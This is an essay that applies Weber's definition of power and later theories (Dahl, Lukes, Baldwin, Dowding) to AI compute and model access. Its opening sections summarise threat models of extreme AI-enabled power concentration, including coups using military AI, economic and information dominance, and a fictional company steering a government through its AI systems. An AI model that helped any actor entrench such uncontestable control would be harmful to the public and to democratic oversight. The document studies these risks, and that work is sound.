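# Weber on possessing and exercising power, applied to AI compute and model access

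## What does it mean for AI to concentrate power?

Artificial intelligence (AI) concentrates power when it gives one person, company or state, or a small group of them, much more say over other people's lives than they had before. Earlier technologies also shifted power. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, mentions the printing press, which helped city merchants at the expense of the church, and factory machines, which helped capitalists at the expense of landowners. With AI, researchers worry about an extreme version, in which a handful of people end up with control that nobody else can contest. This differs from the better-known worry that an AI system might escape its makers' control, because the danger comes from the people operating the system, which may do exactly what they want.

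A good deal of writing on AI and power infers how much power a company has from how many chips it owns, which is much easier to find out. The inference is tempting because of what the chips are used for.

### Compute, weights and access

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is physically a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, distinguishes two stages of training. In pretraining, a program runs the model over enormous quantities of text, checks how well it predicts each next fragment, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the program gives the model tasks and strengthens whatever led to good results. This turns a raw text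 predictor into something that can write code, solve science problems or act as an assistant. Running the finished model, whether on a question or on a week's work, is called inference.

Training and inference both take compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips. The research group Epoch AI measures compute by counting the AI chips at work in data centres and scaling each by its speed. Its unit is one H100, a widely used chip from the American firm Nvidia. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025.

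Compute does nothing by itself. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists data, algorithms and compute as the technical inputs to AI, and adds the skilled people who combine them. But compute is unusually easy to check from outside, which partly explains why it gets so much attention. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" when it published measurements of its own AI development in September 2026.

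A frontier model, meaning one at or near the best of its day, needs a great deal of compute. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text. A model with a trillion weights that trains on twenty trillion fragments needs 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for the model Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, took around 5 × 10²⁶. A single H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so it would need about 16,000 years to complete the Grok 4 run. A hundred thousand of them would need about two months at peak speed, and longer in practice because they never sustain that speed throughout a run.

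*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a cluster of a hundred thousand chips costs three to five billion dollars in capital and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. Developers use such a cluster for more than one model, so a single training programme costs less, in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the 2026 frontier. 80,000 Hours puts the cost of Grok 4 at $480 million. The hardware and energy cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

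That final run is only part of the cost. Developers run many experiments first and serve customers afterwards, often with the same chips. Anthropic schedules training around the hours of heaviest use to save money, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). In 2025 it spent about $4.1 billion on compute for training and research and $2.7 billion on inference, according to figures Epoch AI took from press reports. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

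Few organisations can find money on this scale. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that the largest developers are planning infrastructure worth tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits. By Axios' count, the hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large fleets of data centres, were on course to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) says the advantage compounds, since compute makes better models possible, and these bring in customers whose money pays for more compute.

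Still, the cost of training can mislead. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He attributed much of the recent gain in model capabilities to better algorithms as well as more compute, which he still called an important foundation of AI research. Latecomers also catch up with where the leaders used to be, and *Sovereign by necessity?* says that a determined state can always build last year's model. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish the weights of strong models for anyone to download, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that pretraining is becoming a commodity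 while competition moves to inference. That seems right for models a little behind the frontier, but less so for the frontier itself, where spending is still multiplying every year.

Model access is the permission or ability to use a model. Most people have it in a weak form. The developer keeps the weights, runs them on its own or rented machines, and lets customers send requests over the internet, but it can limit or end this access. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model without the developer's permission. 80,000 Hours points out that companies already use models they have not released to the public, and that access to the best models could become very limited if they grow more dangerous or if competition weakens.

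### The fear

People who study these risks write threat models, which are structured accounts of who could cause a harm, by what means and through which steps. The method comes from computer security, where an engineer might trace how a dismissed employee whose password still works could reach the payroll. Spelling out the steps is useful because any of them may be implausible, and because each is a place where somebody could intervene. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the same method to power. It argues that concentration alone does not establish a catastrophe, and that one also has to explain how influence turns into harm and why the available means of correction fail.

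*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by the governance researchers Stead and Hobbs, defines the extreme case as a scenario in which AI lets one actor or a small group gain enough power to strip most people of any serious say, and in which this becomes an order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". The power may be economic, political, military or epistemic (control over what people know and believe). Stead and Hobbs call the second condition entrenchment. Because the definition requires it, it excludes a monopoly that a court can still break up, however rich, and a junta that another junta can overthrow.

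*Automatic Authorities* (2024), by the philosopher Seth Lazar, treats power as a relation between agents. How concentrated it is depends on how many people one agent has power over, how strongly, and in which parts of their lives, not on how many chips the agent has.

80,000 Hours argues that AI in particular could concentrate power because it could replace human labour. Large undertakings have always needed many people, who want wages and must be persuaded that the work is worth doing, or at least not terrible. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. If AI systems can do most of that work, a small group with access to the best systems can manage without most of those people. There may also be a feedback loop: a developer whose AI can do AI research might use it to build better systems, use those to build better ones still, and get far ahead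 of its rivals.

The two accounts describe four main routes to control. A group could seize a state, for instance by building military AI systems that obey one official rather than the law and then using them in a coup. It could dominate the economy, owning so much of the machinery that does the world's work that governments depend on the taxes it pays and find it hard to refuse its demands. It could control information, so that people who would have objected do not learn what is happening or cannot organise against it. Or one country could gain such military superiority through AI-enabled weapons and intelligence that its rivals could no longer deter it.

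These routes can reinforce one another, and 80,000 Hours worries most about combinations, though the experts it consulted disagree about which route matters most. In its fictional example, a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The US government, afraid of falling behind China, puts all American AI development under a council, where Apex obtains three of the nine seats and supplies the computer systems. Later the president proposes to block a merger that would give the combined firm 60% of the compute for American AI. The council's economic models forecast collapse if the president goes ahead, and the proposal is dropped. By 2035, without a coup, a few executives get their way on every major decision through thousands of small recommendations from their AI systems.

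Nothing like the extreme outcome has happened so far, so the case for it rests on arguments about mechanisms and on historical analogy. 80,000 Hours calls its own economic scenarios quite speculative and gives several reasons why power might stay spread out. Progress in the abilities that matter most could level off. The feedback loop could be weak, which would let the laggards catch up. Commercial competition could keep strong models in many hands. Voters, the press and most people who are powerful today also stand to lose if power concentrates, and they will resist if they can tell what is happening.

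### A firm with chips and an agency without

A hypothetical firm owns a million AI chips and has rented them all out on long contracts. Its customers decide which models to train and whom to serve. A government agency in the same country owns no chips, but the law allows it to order the firm to switch off its data centres. Which of them has power?

Any ranking by compute would put the firm near the top and leave out the agency, even though one order from the agency would stop the firm and all its tenants at once. But the agency might never dare to give that order, or the firm might defeat it in court. The tenants, meanwhile, use all of the chips without owning any. The example is artificially tidy, but such arrangements exist. Epoch AI reported that in 2026 xAI agreed to rent an entire data centre, with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, to its competitor Anthropic.

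Writers on AI usually approach questions like this one with a definition from the German sociologist Max Weber, for whom power was the chance of getting one's way even against resistance. But they often follow the definition with a list of resources. Stead and Hobbs borrow Weber's wording, then give market shares for chips and computing capacity to show how hardware could empower a few actors. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) cites Weber among its authorities on physical power, which it matches in a table with military capabilities, law enforcement and control over critical infrastructure.

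*The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes a way to measure the power of different groups over AI and over one another. It quotes Weber, describes resources as "inert and passive" by themselves, and lists the reduction of power to resources as a common mistake. The index therefore has separate entries for the means an actor uses and for how far the actor can change what others do. Yet when the paper discusses where disparities are growing now, it concludes that the technology sector is gaining power, citing falling hardware costs, rising private investment and the wide availability of capable models. That conclusion may well be right, but the three trends concern what actors hold or can buy, and none of them is a case of one actor prevailing over another.

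Other authors distinguish having resources from achieving results with them. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, attributes the dominance of Google, Meta and Microsoft to the data, infrastructure and money they amassed, which it says let them edge out competitors or buy them. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), which deals with AI agents inside organisations, also starts from Weber. It looks for whoever can actually secure compliance, regardless of the organisation chart, and does not list resources.

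Counting resources is practical because chips sit in buildings and appear in company accounts, while an actor's chance of prevailing is hard to observe until somebody resists. But inferring that chance from resources requires an argument. The following paragraphs examine this inference, starting with what Weber's definition implies.

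## What did Max Weber say about having power and using it?

Max Weber (1864–1920) studied law, held chairs in economics and became one of the founders of sociology. His definition of power comes from *Economy and Society*, a huge, unfinished comparative work published after his death, in 1921 and 1922. A. M. Henderson and the American sociologist Talcott Parsons translated its first part in 1947 as *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*. In his introduction, Parsons warned that Weber had left even this part seriously incomplete and had never wanted to build a system. The warning matters because later writers have drawn a good deal of doctrine from Weber's definition of power, which is a single sentence.

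In *Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft*, Weber (1921) defined power (*Macht*) as any chance, within a social relationship, of carrying out one's own will even against resistance, whatever that chance rests on.

### The definition, clause by clause

*Chance* here means roughly probability. Other Germans of Weber's time had similar ideas about power. Albert Schäffle described it in 1903 as the ability to overcome social resistance. According to Anter, in *Power and Rulership in Max Weber*, the word *Chance* is what makes Weber's version original. Weber remarked elsewhere in his own book that such a chance may be very great or vanishingly small. Power therefore comes in degrees, and an actor's chance of prevailing may vary from almost none to near certainty depending on the matter.

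Weber used no formulas, but one can write the idea as a conditional probability:

P(A gets its way over some matter, given that A tries and B resists).

A regulator that issues no orders this year has no successes to count. But if the firms it regulates would comply with nine in ten orders, its chance of having any given order obeyed is 0.9 all year.

The political scientist Norman Uphoff also treats probability as central to Weber's definition of power. In *Analytical Considerations of 'Power' as the Basis and the Goal of 'Empowerment'* (2012), he observes that an attempt has either succeeded or failed once it is over, but beforehand even a very powerful actor's chance of success is somewhat below 1. He then suggests that 0.75 could stand for a favourable compromise and 0.5 for getting half of what one wanted. Those figures measure how much an actor gets, while Weber's definition concerns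 the chance of success. An even chance of winning a whole province, for example, differs from the certainty of getting half of it. A chance is also hard to infer from events. An actor whose chance is 0.9 still loses one dispute in ten, so a single defeat is weak evidence that it lacked power.

The phrase *within a social relationship* means that one has power over somebody in particular. A company may have a lot of power over a small supplier and hardly any over the tax office. Uphoff takes the phrase to mean lasting relationships rather than chance encounters. He concedes that this reading may seem too restrictive, but it suits his subject, the everyday condition of the poor.

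Weber's phrase *one's own will* restricts power to intended results. Suppose a company builds so many data centres that household electricity bills rise, a result it neither wanted nor needed. It has caused the increase, but it has not exercised power over the households in Weber's sense. Uphoff also distinguishes power from mere causation, but he points out that if power means getting what one wants, a person who wants very little and gets it looks more powerful than someone who wants a great deal and gets a tenth of it.

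English readers can easily misread the clause about resistance because Parsons and Henderson translated it as "despite resistance", which sounds as though somebody must resist every time. The German *auch gegen Widerstreben* means "even against resistance". On that wording, an actor has power even when nobody resists, provided it would have had a chance of prevailing if somebody had. Power doesn't require consent either. Anter points out that the people subject to it may hate the powerful person or rebel, and that the relationship ends only when the chance of prevailing is gone.

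Uphoff, who paraphrases the clause with "despite", thinks Weber was referring to the cost of getting one's way, and argues that achieving a goal without cost or effort hardly shows power. This argument is incomplete, because a ruler whom everyone knows to be unbeatable meets no resistance and secures obedience with little cost or effort, yet nobody would call that ruler weak. Uphoff also says earlier in the paper that the most pervasive power is often tacit.

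The last clause, *no matter what this chance rests on*, has had the most lasting influence. It separates the chance from its basis. In a note to the definition, Weber added that any quality of a person and any combination of circumstances may put someone in a position to impose their will. Uphoff thinks this clause connects the concept to the real world most firmly. Weber didn't list the bases of power, but Uphoff and Warren Ilchman sorted them into six kinds of resource: economic, social, political, informational, moral and physical. In these terms, chips and money are economic resources, unpublished knowledge of how to train a model is informational, and an official's right to speak for the state is political.

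The clause implies that two actors with quite different resources can have the same power over a third. It also implies that even a complete list of someone's resources is a list of reasons to expect that they have a certain chance of getting their way despite resistance. Weber did not spell out either implication.

### Why Weber preferred to study rule

After defining power, Weber put the concept aside as "sociologically amorphous" (Keith Tribe's 2019 translation), because the last clause of his definition allows power to have any basis. A kidnapper, a much-loved headmaster and the only doctor in a remote valley all have power, on different bases. A sociologist who learns only that somebody has power therefore knows very little about how it works or how long it will last.

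He therefore turned to rule (*Herrschaft*), which he defined as the chance that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. Latin and Old High German already had words for a lord's position over particular people and things, but Maurer (2021) explains in *Herrschaft und Macht* that Weber was the first to define *Herrschaft* precisely as a general category for analysing social relationships. Translators have never agreed on an English word. Parsons chose "imperative control" and Tribe "rulership". The international relations scholar Stefano Guzzini keeps the German because he thinks each common translation captures only part of it. Guzzini (2007) explains in *Re-reading Weber* that "domination" suggests the force in the background, "rule" the regular right to command, and "authority" the belief that the command is legitimate.

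Weber called rule a special case of power that requires a command with some definite content and identifiable people who obey it. By obedience he meant that people act as though the content of the command had become their own reason for acting, simply because someone entitled to command gave it, and regardless of what they think of its merits. They must also have some interest in obeying, even if only from habit or calculation, so rule, unlike power in general, always requires at least some willingness to obey. Rule over large numbers of people normally also requires an administrative staff to carry out the commands and a belief that the ruler has a right to give them.

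Anter thinks Weber gave up on the concept of power too early. Weber could have sorted power into types, as he did with rule, and because he did not, the concept lay undeveloped for decades. Guzzini explains the choice by Weber's aim, which was to understand how whole societies hold together and how the modern Western state came about. People have struggled for power in every period, so the struggle cannot explain why periods differ, whereas their reasons for obeying do change. This seems a good account of Weber's motive, even if Anter is right that the choice held the concept back. Guzzini adds that later scholars used Weber's definition without the theory around it. The American political scientist Robert Dahl and his followers used a version of it to find out who prevailed in particular decisions, which had never been Weber's main interest.

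### The bank that dictates terms and the bank that gives orders

Weber used the example of a bank to show where power ends and rule begins. In an older manuscript, which Anter summarises, a large credit bank has a monopoly in the capital market and can dictate the terms of its loans. The bank's position becomes more comfortable if its directors join the supervisory board of a company that wants credit, because it can then issue orders to the company's executives through the board.

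In the later text, Weber gives the example of a big bank that can force other banks into a cartel. He says this amounts to rule only if the big bank's management can give the other banks orders and claim that they must obey, if they are likely to obey because these are orders, whatever the content, and if the big bank supervises the results. Otherwise, he groups a monopolist's ability to dictate terms with the influence that people gain from erotic attractiveness or from skill in sport or discussion.

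For Weber, the existence of a contract does not determine whether one party has authority over the other. A worker can ask a court to make the employer pay the agreed wages, but Weber denies that this gives the worker authority over the employer, because the worker has only a right to payment. The employer does have authority over the worker, through the instructions and rules of the workplace, even though the worker entered the contract freely.

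The banks illustrate a wider contrast that, Guzzini reports, Weber drew in the older manuscript. Control may come from a constellation of interests, as in a monopoly market, or from authority, where one side has a right to command and the other a duty to obey. Under a constellation of interests, people comply because it is their best option, and Weber counted this as voluntary. He called both kinds of control *Herrschaft* in the manuscript, but later used the word only for authority. He admitted that people may find control through interests more oppressive than authority because no rules regulate it.

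Anter shows that Weber's early drafts often use *Herrschaft* (rule) where his later vocabulary would require *Macht* (power). In the final version, Weber no longer calls the monopolist's position *Herrschaft*, but he still regards the monopolist as powerful. Anyone who cites him on large companies would therefore be wrong to conclude from his narrow definition of rule that he thought monopolies powerless.

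Guzzini nevertheless finds the narrowing remarkable for a sociologist. He argues that it gives the theory a liberal, "almost libertarian" touch, because it treats exchange as free regardless of how much freedom the weaker party has. In a sense, a borrower with only one possible lender does choose to sign. But Weber's purpose was classification, and he acknowledged many intermediate steps between ordinary debt and debt slavery. Because one often cannot draw a sharp line in practice, he wrote, it is all the more important to draw it clearly in analysis.

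Selling compute involves the same intermediate steps. Suppose one company rents out most of the advanced chips in a country. It raises its prices, demands three-year contracts and serves its favourite customers first. A small AI developer dislikes these terms but signs because otherwise it couldn't train anything. The seller has economic power over the developer, based on a constellation of interests. If a second seller opened with plenty of available chips, the first would immediately lose much of that power, even though it would still own all its chips.

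Suppose the contract also requires the developer to report what it trains, and a later version requires the seller's approval for each new model. Finally the seller takes seats on the developer's board, and the developer's managers drop projects because the seller tells them to, without asking why. By then the seller rules the developer, though nobody could say on which day that began, and the number of chips may have stayed the same.

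### Can anyone possess power?

Anter reads Weber as saying that nobody can "have" or "possess" power, because it arises from action and remains bound to it. He contrasts Weber with Thomas Hobbes, who imagined power as a kind of good, and finds a view similar to Weber's in Michel Foucault, for whom power exists only when somebody puts it into action. If Anter is right, it makes no sense to ask how much unused power a company has.

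This is hard to accept because Weber defined power as a *Chance*, and a chance can exist before anyone acts on it. A chess player may have an 80% chance of beating an opponent before either of them sits down. In Anter's own account of the definition, the power relationship ends only when the chance of prevailing is gone, so it must continue through the long periods when nobody is giving orders or resisting them.

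Anter is still right that power is not a thing one can own apart from a relationship. The chess player's 80% chance of winning falls if the opponent takes lessons, even though the player is as good as before. Power in Weber's sense also depends on what other people are able and willing to do, since it is a chance that people will act in certain ways. Weber treats legitimacy similarly, as the probability that people will have the appropriate attitudes and behave accordingly. But it does not follow that power exists only while somebody is acting.

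Weber wrote that rule depends only on the actual presence of someone successfully issuing orders to others. This remark supports Anter better than Weber's definition of power does, because it sounds like a description of exercise. But Weber was explaining that rule can exist without an administrative staff or an organised group, and he had just defined rule, like power, as a chance. The head of a household, his example of a ruler without a staff, still rules when he has no orders to give.

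Guzzini notes that Weber defined struggle (*Kampf*) in almost the same terms as power, as action that aims to impose one's own will against the resistance of others. Guzzini uses the similarity to show how closely Weber tied politics to conflict. The definitions also differ in an important way, because struggle is something people do and power is their chance of succeeding. A feared government may have power without any struggle, and people in a doomed uprising have very little power even though they are struggling. This is probably the closest Weber came to separating having power from using it, but he did not develop the distinction. He never states a doctrine that power has two parts, possession and exercise, or explains how someone gets from one to the other.

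Later readers of Weber added a distinction between holding resources and using them. Uphoff's scheme, which draws on his 1969 work with Ilchman and his own 1989 article, separates the resources people hold, the skills and processes through which they use them, and the results they achieve. He insists that "none of these is power itself". In his view, resources give only incomplete power. He compares skill to a coefficient that multiplies resources, so without any skill even the largest holdings are useless. On possession, he says only that nobody can possess power *unconditionally*, which is more cautious than Anter's position and closer to Weber's wording.

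Uphoff goes too far in another direction when he says that the probabilities are only estimates and not real. An analyst who overrates a company is wrong about its power but does not increase it. The chance depends on the company's resources, its skill and the people who might resist, all of which may differ from what the analyst believes. But Uphoff's distinction between resources, their use and power itself fits Weber's definition well, especially the last clause, which leaves open what the chance rests on. A writer can fairly cite Weber's word *Chance* and that clause in support of the distinction, but the rest comes from Weber's readers.

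## Is power a resource, a capacity or an act?

The contrast between possessing and exercising power covers three things: what an actor holds, what it could bring about if it tried, and what it does. A company that owns a hundred thousand chips has a resource. If a company could get a law changed by asking but has never asked, it has a capacity, regardless of what it owns. People might say that either company possesses power without exercising it, so "possession" can refer to a resource or a capacity.

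### Two fallacies

A sealed bottle of whisky has the power to make people drunk. Philosophers call the alcohol that gives it this power the vehicle, and the power is exercised when somebody gets drunk. The power itself is distinct from both, and the bottle has it even when nobody is drunk. In *Power*, the social theorist Steven Lukes (2005) quotes the philosopher Anthony Kenny, who complained that great thinkers had confused these things. David Hume called the distinction between a power and its exercise frivolous and wanted to reduce powers to their exercise. René Descartes wanted to reduce the powers of physical bodies to their vehicles, namely their geometrical properties. Lukes and the political theorist Peter Morriss apply the point to politics, calling the first mistake the exercise fallacy and the second the vehicle fallacy.

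Lukes accuses Robert Dahl of the exercise fallacy, which is recognising power only where an actor visibly uses it. In 1956 the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in *The Power Elite* that the people at the top of the corporations, the state and the armed forces dominated American society. He thought that holding positions from which they could take decisions mattered more than whether they took them. Dahl replied in 1958 that Mills had never tested the claim. A proper test, he said, would need a well-defined group, a fair sample of important decisions in which that group wanted something different from everybody else, and evidence that it regularly got its way. Dahl then studied urban renewal, school desegregation and party nominations in the city of New Haven, found that different people won on different issues, and concluded that the city had no ruling elite.

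Studying a sample of disputed decisions has the great merit that it can prove the researcher wrong. But it misses an actor whom nobody dares to oppose, because that actor's decisions are never disputed and so never enter the sample. Lukes objects that victories can be very misleading about where power lies, though he admits that his original 1974 text also dealt only with the exercise of power.

The vehicle fallacy is to equate power with the things that confer it. Lukes finds it among sociologists who equate power with wealth and status, and among military analysts who equate it with forces and weapons. His examples are Vietnam and postwar Iraq, where the United States had far more aircraft, artillery and money than its opponents but could not secure the political results it wanted. Lukes accepts a victory as evidence of power and a stock of weapons as a clue to it, but he holds that power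 itself is a capacity.

Some critics doubt that a capacity can explain anything. In a play by Molière, a doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive power. Lukes reports that the sociologist Bruno Latour considered power about as useful an explanation, because calling a ruler powerful only summarises the fact that other people obey, which is what needs explaining. Menge makes a related objection in *The role of power in social explanation*. A general theory of power would have to identify a stable causal capacity that works in much the same way under very different social conditions. Menge examines attempts to ground such a capacity in force, access to resources or collective acceptance, and argues that they all fail.

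This is a good reason not to explain an outcome by saying that the winner was powerful, but a weaker reason to give up the concept of power, because people also use it to plan. Lukes cites the political philosopher Brian Barry's remark that the powerful people in any society must include those the CIA would want to bribe. Before paying a bribe, the CIA needs to know what an official could do if he tried. His past decisions and the size of his department are only evidence of that. Someone writing a threat model has much the same problem. If Menge is right that no single capacity works everywhere, they have to estimate an actor's capacity separately for each matter.

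### Dahl's terms and his measure

In *The Concept of Power*, published a year before he criticised Mills, Dahl proposed a way to express power in symbols. He started from the intuition that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A policeman who diverts traffic into a side street has power over the drivers, but a man who stands on an American street corner and commands them to keep to the right does not, because they would do so anyway.

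Dahl uses four terms to describe such a relation. The *base* of A's power consists of everything A can exploit to affect B's behaviour. A president who wants something from a senator can draw on patronage, the veto and personal charm. Dahl calls the base "inert, passive", because it has no effect until A does something with it. What A does, such as promising a judgeship or threatening a veto, is the *means*. The *scope* consists of the responses A can get from B, such as a vote for a bill. The *amount* is the difference that A's action makes to the probability of the response:

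M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w).

In Dahl's example, a student called Jones has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from Dahl makes no difference, but a threat to fail Jones in the course raises the chance to 99%. The amount of Dahl's power over Jones's holiday reading, M, is therefore 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The man on the street corner has an M of zero, because the drivers would keep to the right anyway. M can also be negative. Dahl imagines that asking his son to stay at home and mow the lawn inevitably makes the boy go swimming, when he would otherwise have stayed at home.

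The measure also applies to access to AI models. Suppose a developer supplies a model to a hospital-software firm and wants the firm to drop a product that competes with one of the developer's. The probability that the firm drops the product is 0.2 without a threat and 0.7 if the developer threatens to withdraw the model, so M is 0.5. The base is the developer's control of the weights and servers, the means is the threat, and the scope is whether the firm drops this product.

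Now another developer releases a model that would serve the firm almost as well. The first developer's same threat raises the probability only to 0.25, and M falls to 0.05. The first developer has lost nine tenths of its power over the firm in this matter, though it still has the same weights, servers and right to end the contract.

The change would not show up in an inventory of the developer's resources or a list of the threats it has made, and it might not show up in the results either. If one compared a single threat made when the firm had the substitute with a single threat made when it did not, the firm would react the same way both times in 40% of cases. In another 7.5%, it would give in only when it had the substitute, the opposite of what one would expect.

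M measures power over one firm in one matter, and Dahl doubted that one could add such amounts up. He could get each of ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather leave town. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from staying too long. Dahl thought one could not say who had more power without first deciding how to compare examinations with parking. Lukes likewise concludes that one can assess an actor's overall power only by judging which outcomes matter more. A judge who can impose a death sentence has more power than one who cannot, but only because a death sentence matters so much. Any ranking of AI companies by total power involves such judgements, whether or not its compilers state them.

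Lukes's charge fits Dahl's research in New Haven better than it fits Dahl's definition. In the formula, M compares what B would do in two situations, only one of which can occur on any given occasion. M therefore measures capacity, although a researcher can usually estimate it only from cases in which somebody has acted.

### Good cards in the wrong game

Dahl observed that people who compare the bases of power assume that different bases will produce different responses. In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), the international relations scholar David Baldwin collected cases where this assumption failed. The United States lost to a much poorer enemy in Vietnam, Arab states defied it, and tiny Israel greatly influenced American foreign policy. Baldwin called such failed predictions the "paradox of unrealized power".

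Baldwin argued that a stronger side can fail because its resources don't suit the task, whereas the usual explanation is that it lacked the skill or the will to use them. He compared such a failure to that of a card player who "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". Bombers with nuclear weapons, for example, may deter a nuclear attack, but they were no help in rescuing the *Pueblo*, an American spy ship that North Korea seized in 1968, and more skill or determination would not have changed that.

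Baldwin contrasts such resources with money. The owner of an oil field can easily convert it into a factory, because money serves as a medium of exchange. A state that can deter nuclear attacks has no comparable way to exchange this ability for the leadership of the Third World. Some resources are more versatile than others, and Baldwin ranks money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats near the top, and hula hoops and two-headed goats near the bottom. But he thinks that no political resource is nearly as versatile as money is in the market, and that a resource can even become a liability. A candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would be sure to lose, so in Dahl's terms M would be negative.

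Baldwin therefore objects to calling anything a power resource without saying who is trying to get whom to do what. Oil and uranium were not power resources before anyone had a use for them. An architect's pile of bricks may be enough for a birdhouse but not for a cathedral. Baldwin thinks general theories are still possible, even though there are endless combinations of actors and aims. He follows Harold and Margaret Sprout in arguing that most combinations are too remote to bother with, so an analyst can concentrate on the few that seem likely to matter.

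Baldwin's explanation doesn't rule out the usual one, because some actors do use suitable resources badly. But if analysts can always blame a lack of will or skill, they never have to admit that the resources were the wrong ones. A better test is whether a competent and determined actor with the same resources would have succeeded. If so, the actor that failed had the capacity but didn't use it, or used it badly. If not, its resources never gave it that capacity.

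### Can one measure resources relative to other people's?

The political scientist Keith Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, defends counting resources. He argues that the vehicle fallacy is not a fallacy if one measures resources relationally. His example is money, whose power depends on how much other people have. At an auction, a bidder with a million dollars can buy whatever she likes if everyone else has ten thousand, but almost nothing if everyone else has ten million.

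This reply works well for the hospital-software firm. When the substitute appeared, the developer's holdings stayed the same, but the distribution of useful models changed. If we measure the developer's model against the alternatives open to its client, both the resource and the developer's power shrank.

Vietnam is harder for Dowding, because American military superiority was already relative. Anyone comparing the two sides' weapons would still have picked the wrong winner. To pick the right one, they would also have had to consider how much each side was prepared to suffer, whom the villagers supported and what the United States was trying to achieve. Dowding accepts that strategic considerations enter into the concept of power. He mentions research on American state supreme courts, which found that when judges vote in order of seniority, decisions agree with the first voters more often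 than when the order is reversed or random. Each judge has one vote whatever the order, so counting votes would miss the advantage.

An analyst who includes the order of voting, the available substitutes and the likely allies is estimating capacity rather than just listing resources, even if one prefers to call the result a relational measure of resources. Dowding makes a good argument against absolute totals and shows that the vehicle fallacy depends partly on how one measures resources, but his argument does not justify inferring power from holdings alone.

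Whether an actor has power also depends on which circumstances we consider. Morriss distinguishes *ableness*, which is what an actor can do in its actual circumstances, from *ability*, which is what it can do across a range of circumstances. Before the substitute appeared, the developer had the ableness to make its client give in. A developer that would still prevail after three rivals entered the market has the ability. Someone negotiating a contract this week needs to know about ableness, but a threat model for the years ahead should be based on ability, because the circumstances will change.

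### Power that works without use

Dahl's formula can miss A's power when B complies out of fear and A does nothing. The encyclopedia article *Interpersonal Power* reports that Dahl and Herbert Simon objected to inferring anything from a potential that an actor might never use. It also reports that research consistently finds that people leave some of their potential power unused. But Carl Friedrich had argued in 1937 that B may comply because B expects a reward or a punishment, even if A says and does nothing. Lukes gives the example of writers and journalists under authoritarian regimes who censor themselves without the censor having to act.

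Suppose the hospital-software firm has no substitute but has seen the developer cut off another customer. The firm now drops its competing product with probability 0.65 if the developer says nothing, and with probability 0.7 if the developer openly threatens it. M is 0.05, the same as when the firm had a substitute. Yet the developer now usually gets its way without making a threat, whereas in the earlier case it usually failed even after making one.

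The comparison is mistaken because the firm is already afraid, so its behaviour when the developer keeps quiet doesn't show what it would do if the developer had no power. A better comparison is with a similar firm that knows its access is secure. If that firm would drop the product with probability 0.2, fear accounts for 0.45 of the first firm's 0.65. Dahl also required that, for A to have power over B, A's action must come before B's response. This condition helps expose a company president who only announces what the head of sales has already decided, but it excludes cases where B complies early to prevent A's action.

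The sociologist Dennis Wrong defended the idea that power can have effects without being exercised. He defined power as the capacity of some people to produce intended and foreseen effects on others. If B complies because of what A could do, A's capacity is already having an effect, so calling it merely potential would be odd. Wrong acknowledged that such claims raise difficulties. A researcher has to show that B acted out of anticipation and not for reasons of its own. A may also not know that B has complied, which makes it hard to say that A intended the result. Lukes avoids this second problem by also counting unintended effects, so long as A could have foreseen them. This departs from Weber, for whom power meant getting one's own will.

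Barry provides terms for the first difficulty. As Lukes and Haglund (2005) explain in *Power and Luck*, he used *luck* for the probability of getting what one wants without trying, and *decisiveness* for the increase in that probability from trying. In the original example, the developer's luck is 0.2 and its decisiveness 0.5. In the version with the frightened client, its luck is 0.65, but "luck" is a strange name for the result of having cut somebody off.

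Dowding counts advantages as luck even when they recur because of the way society works. Elected governments avoid measures that would ruin business, partly because voters would punish them for the economic damage, so capitalists often get what they want without acting. Dowding calls them systematically lucky, though he allows that they may also be powerful. Lukes and Haglund object that capitalists constrain politicians merely by carrying on with normal business, and that chance is an implausible explanation for results that match capitalists' interests so regularly. They add that capitalists' power varies with political choices, as a comparison of Scandinavia with other countries shows.

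Lukes and Haglund seem right about cases in which politicians give way because they fear what business might do. Dowding's test is still useful for the remaining cases. It distinguishes powerful actors from merely lucky ones by whether they can respond when somebody challenges their interests. The developer was lucky if the hospital-software firm dropped its product because the product was losing money, but had power if the firm would have kept the product without the threat of losing the model. An observer may not be able to tell the two cases apart until a firm resists.

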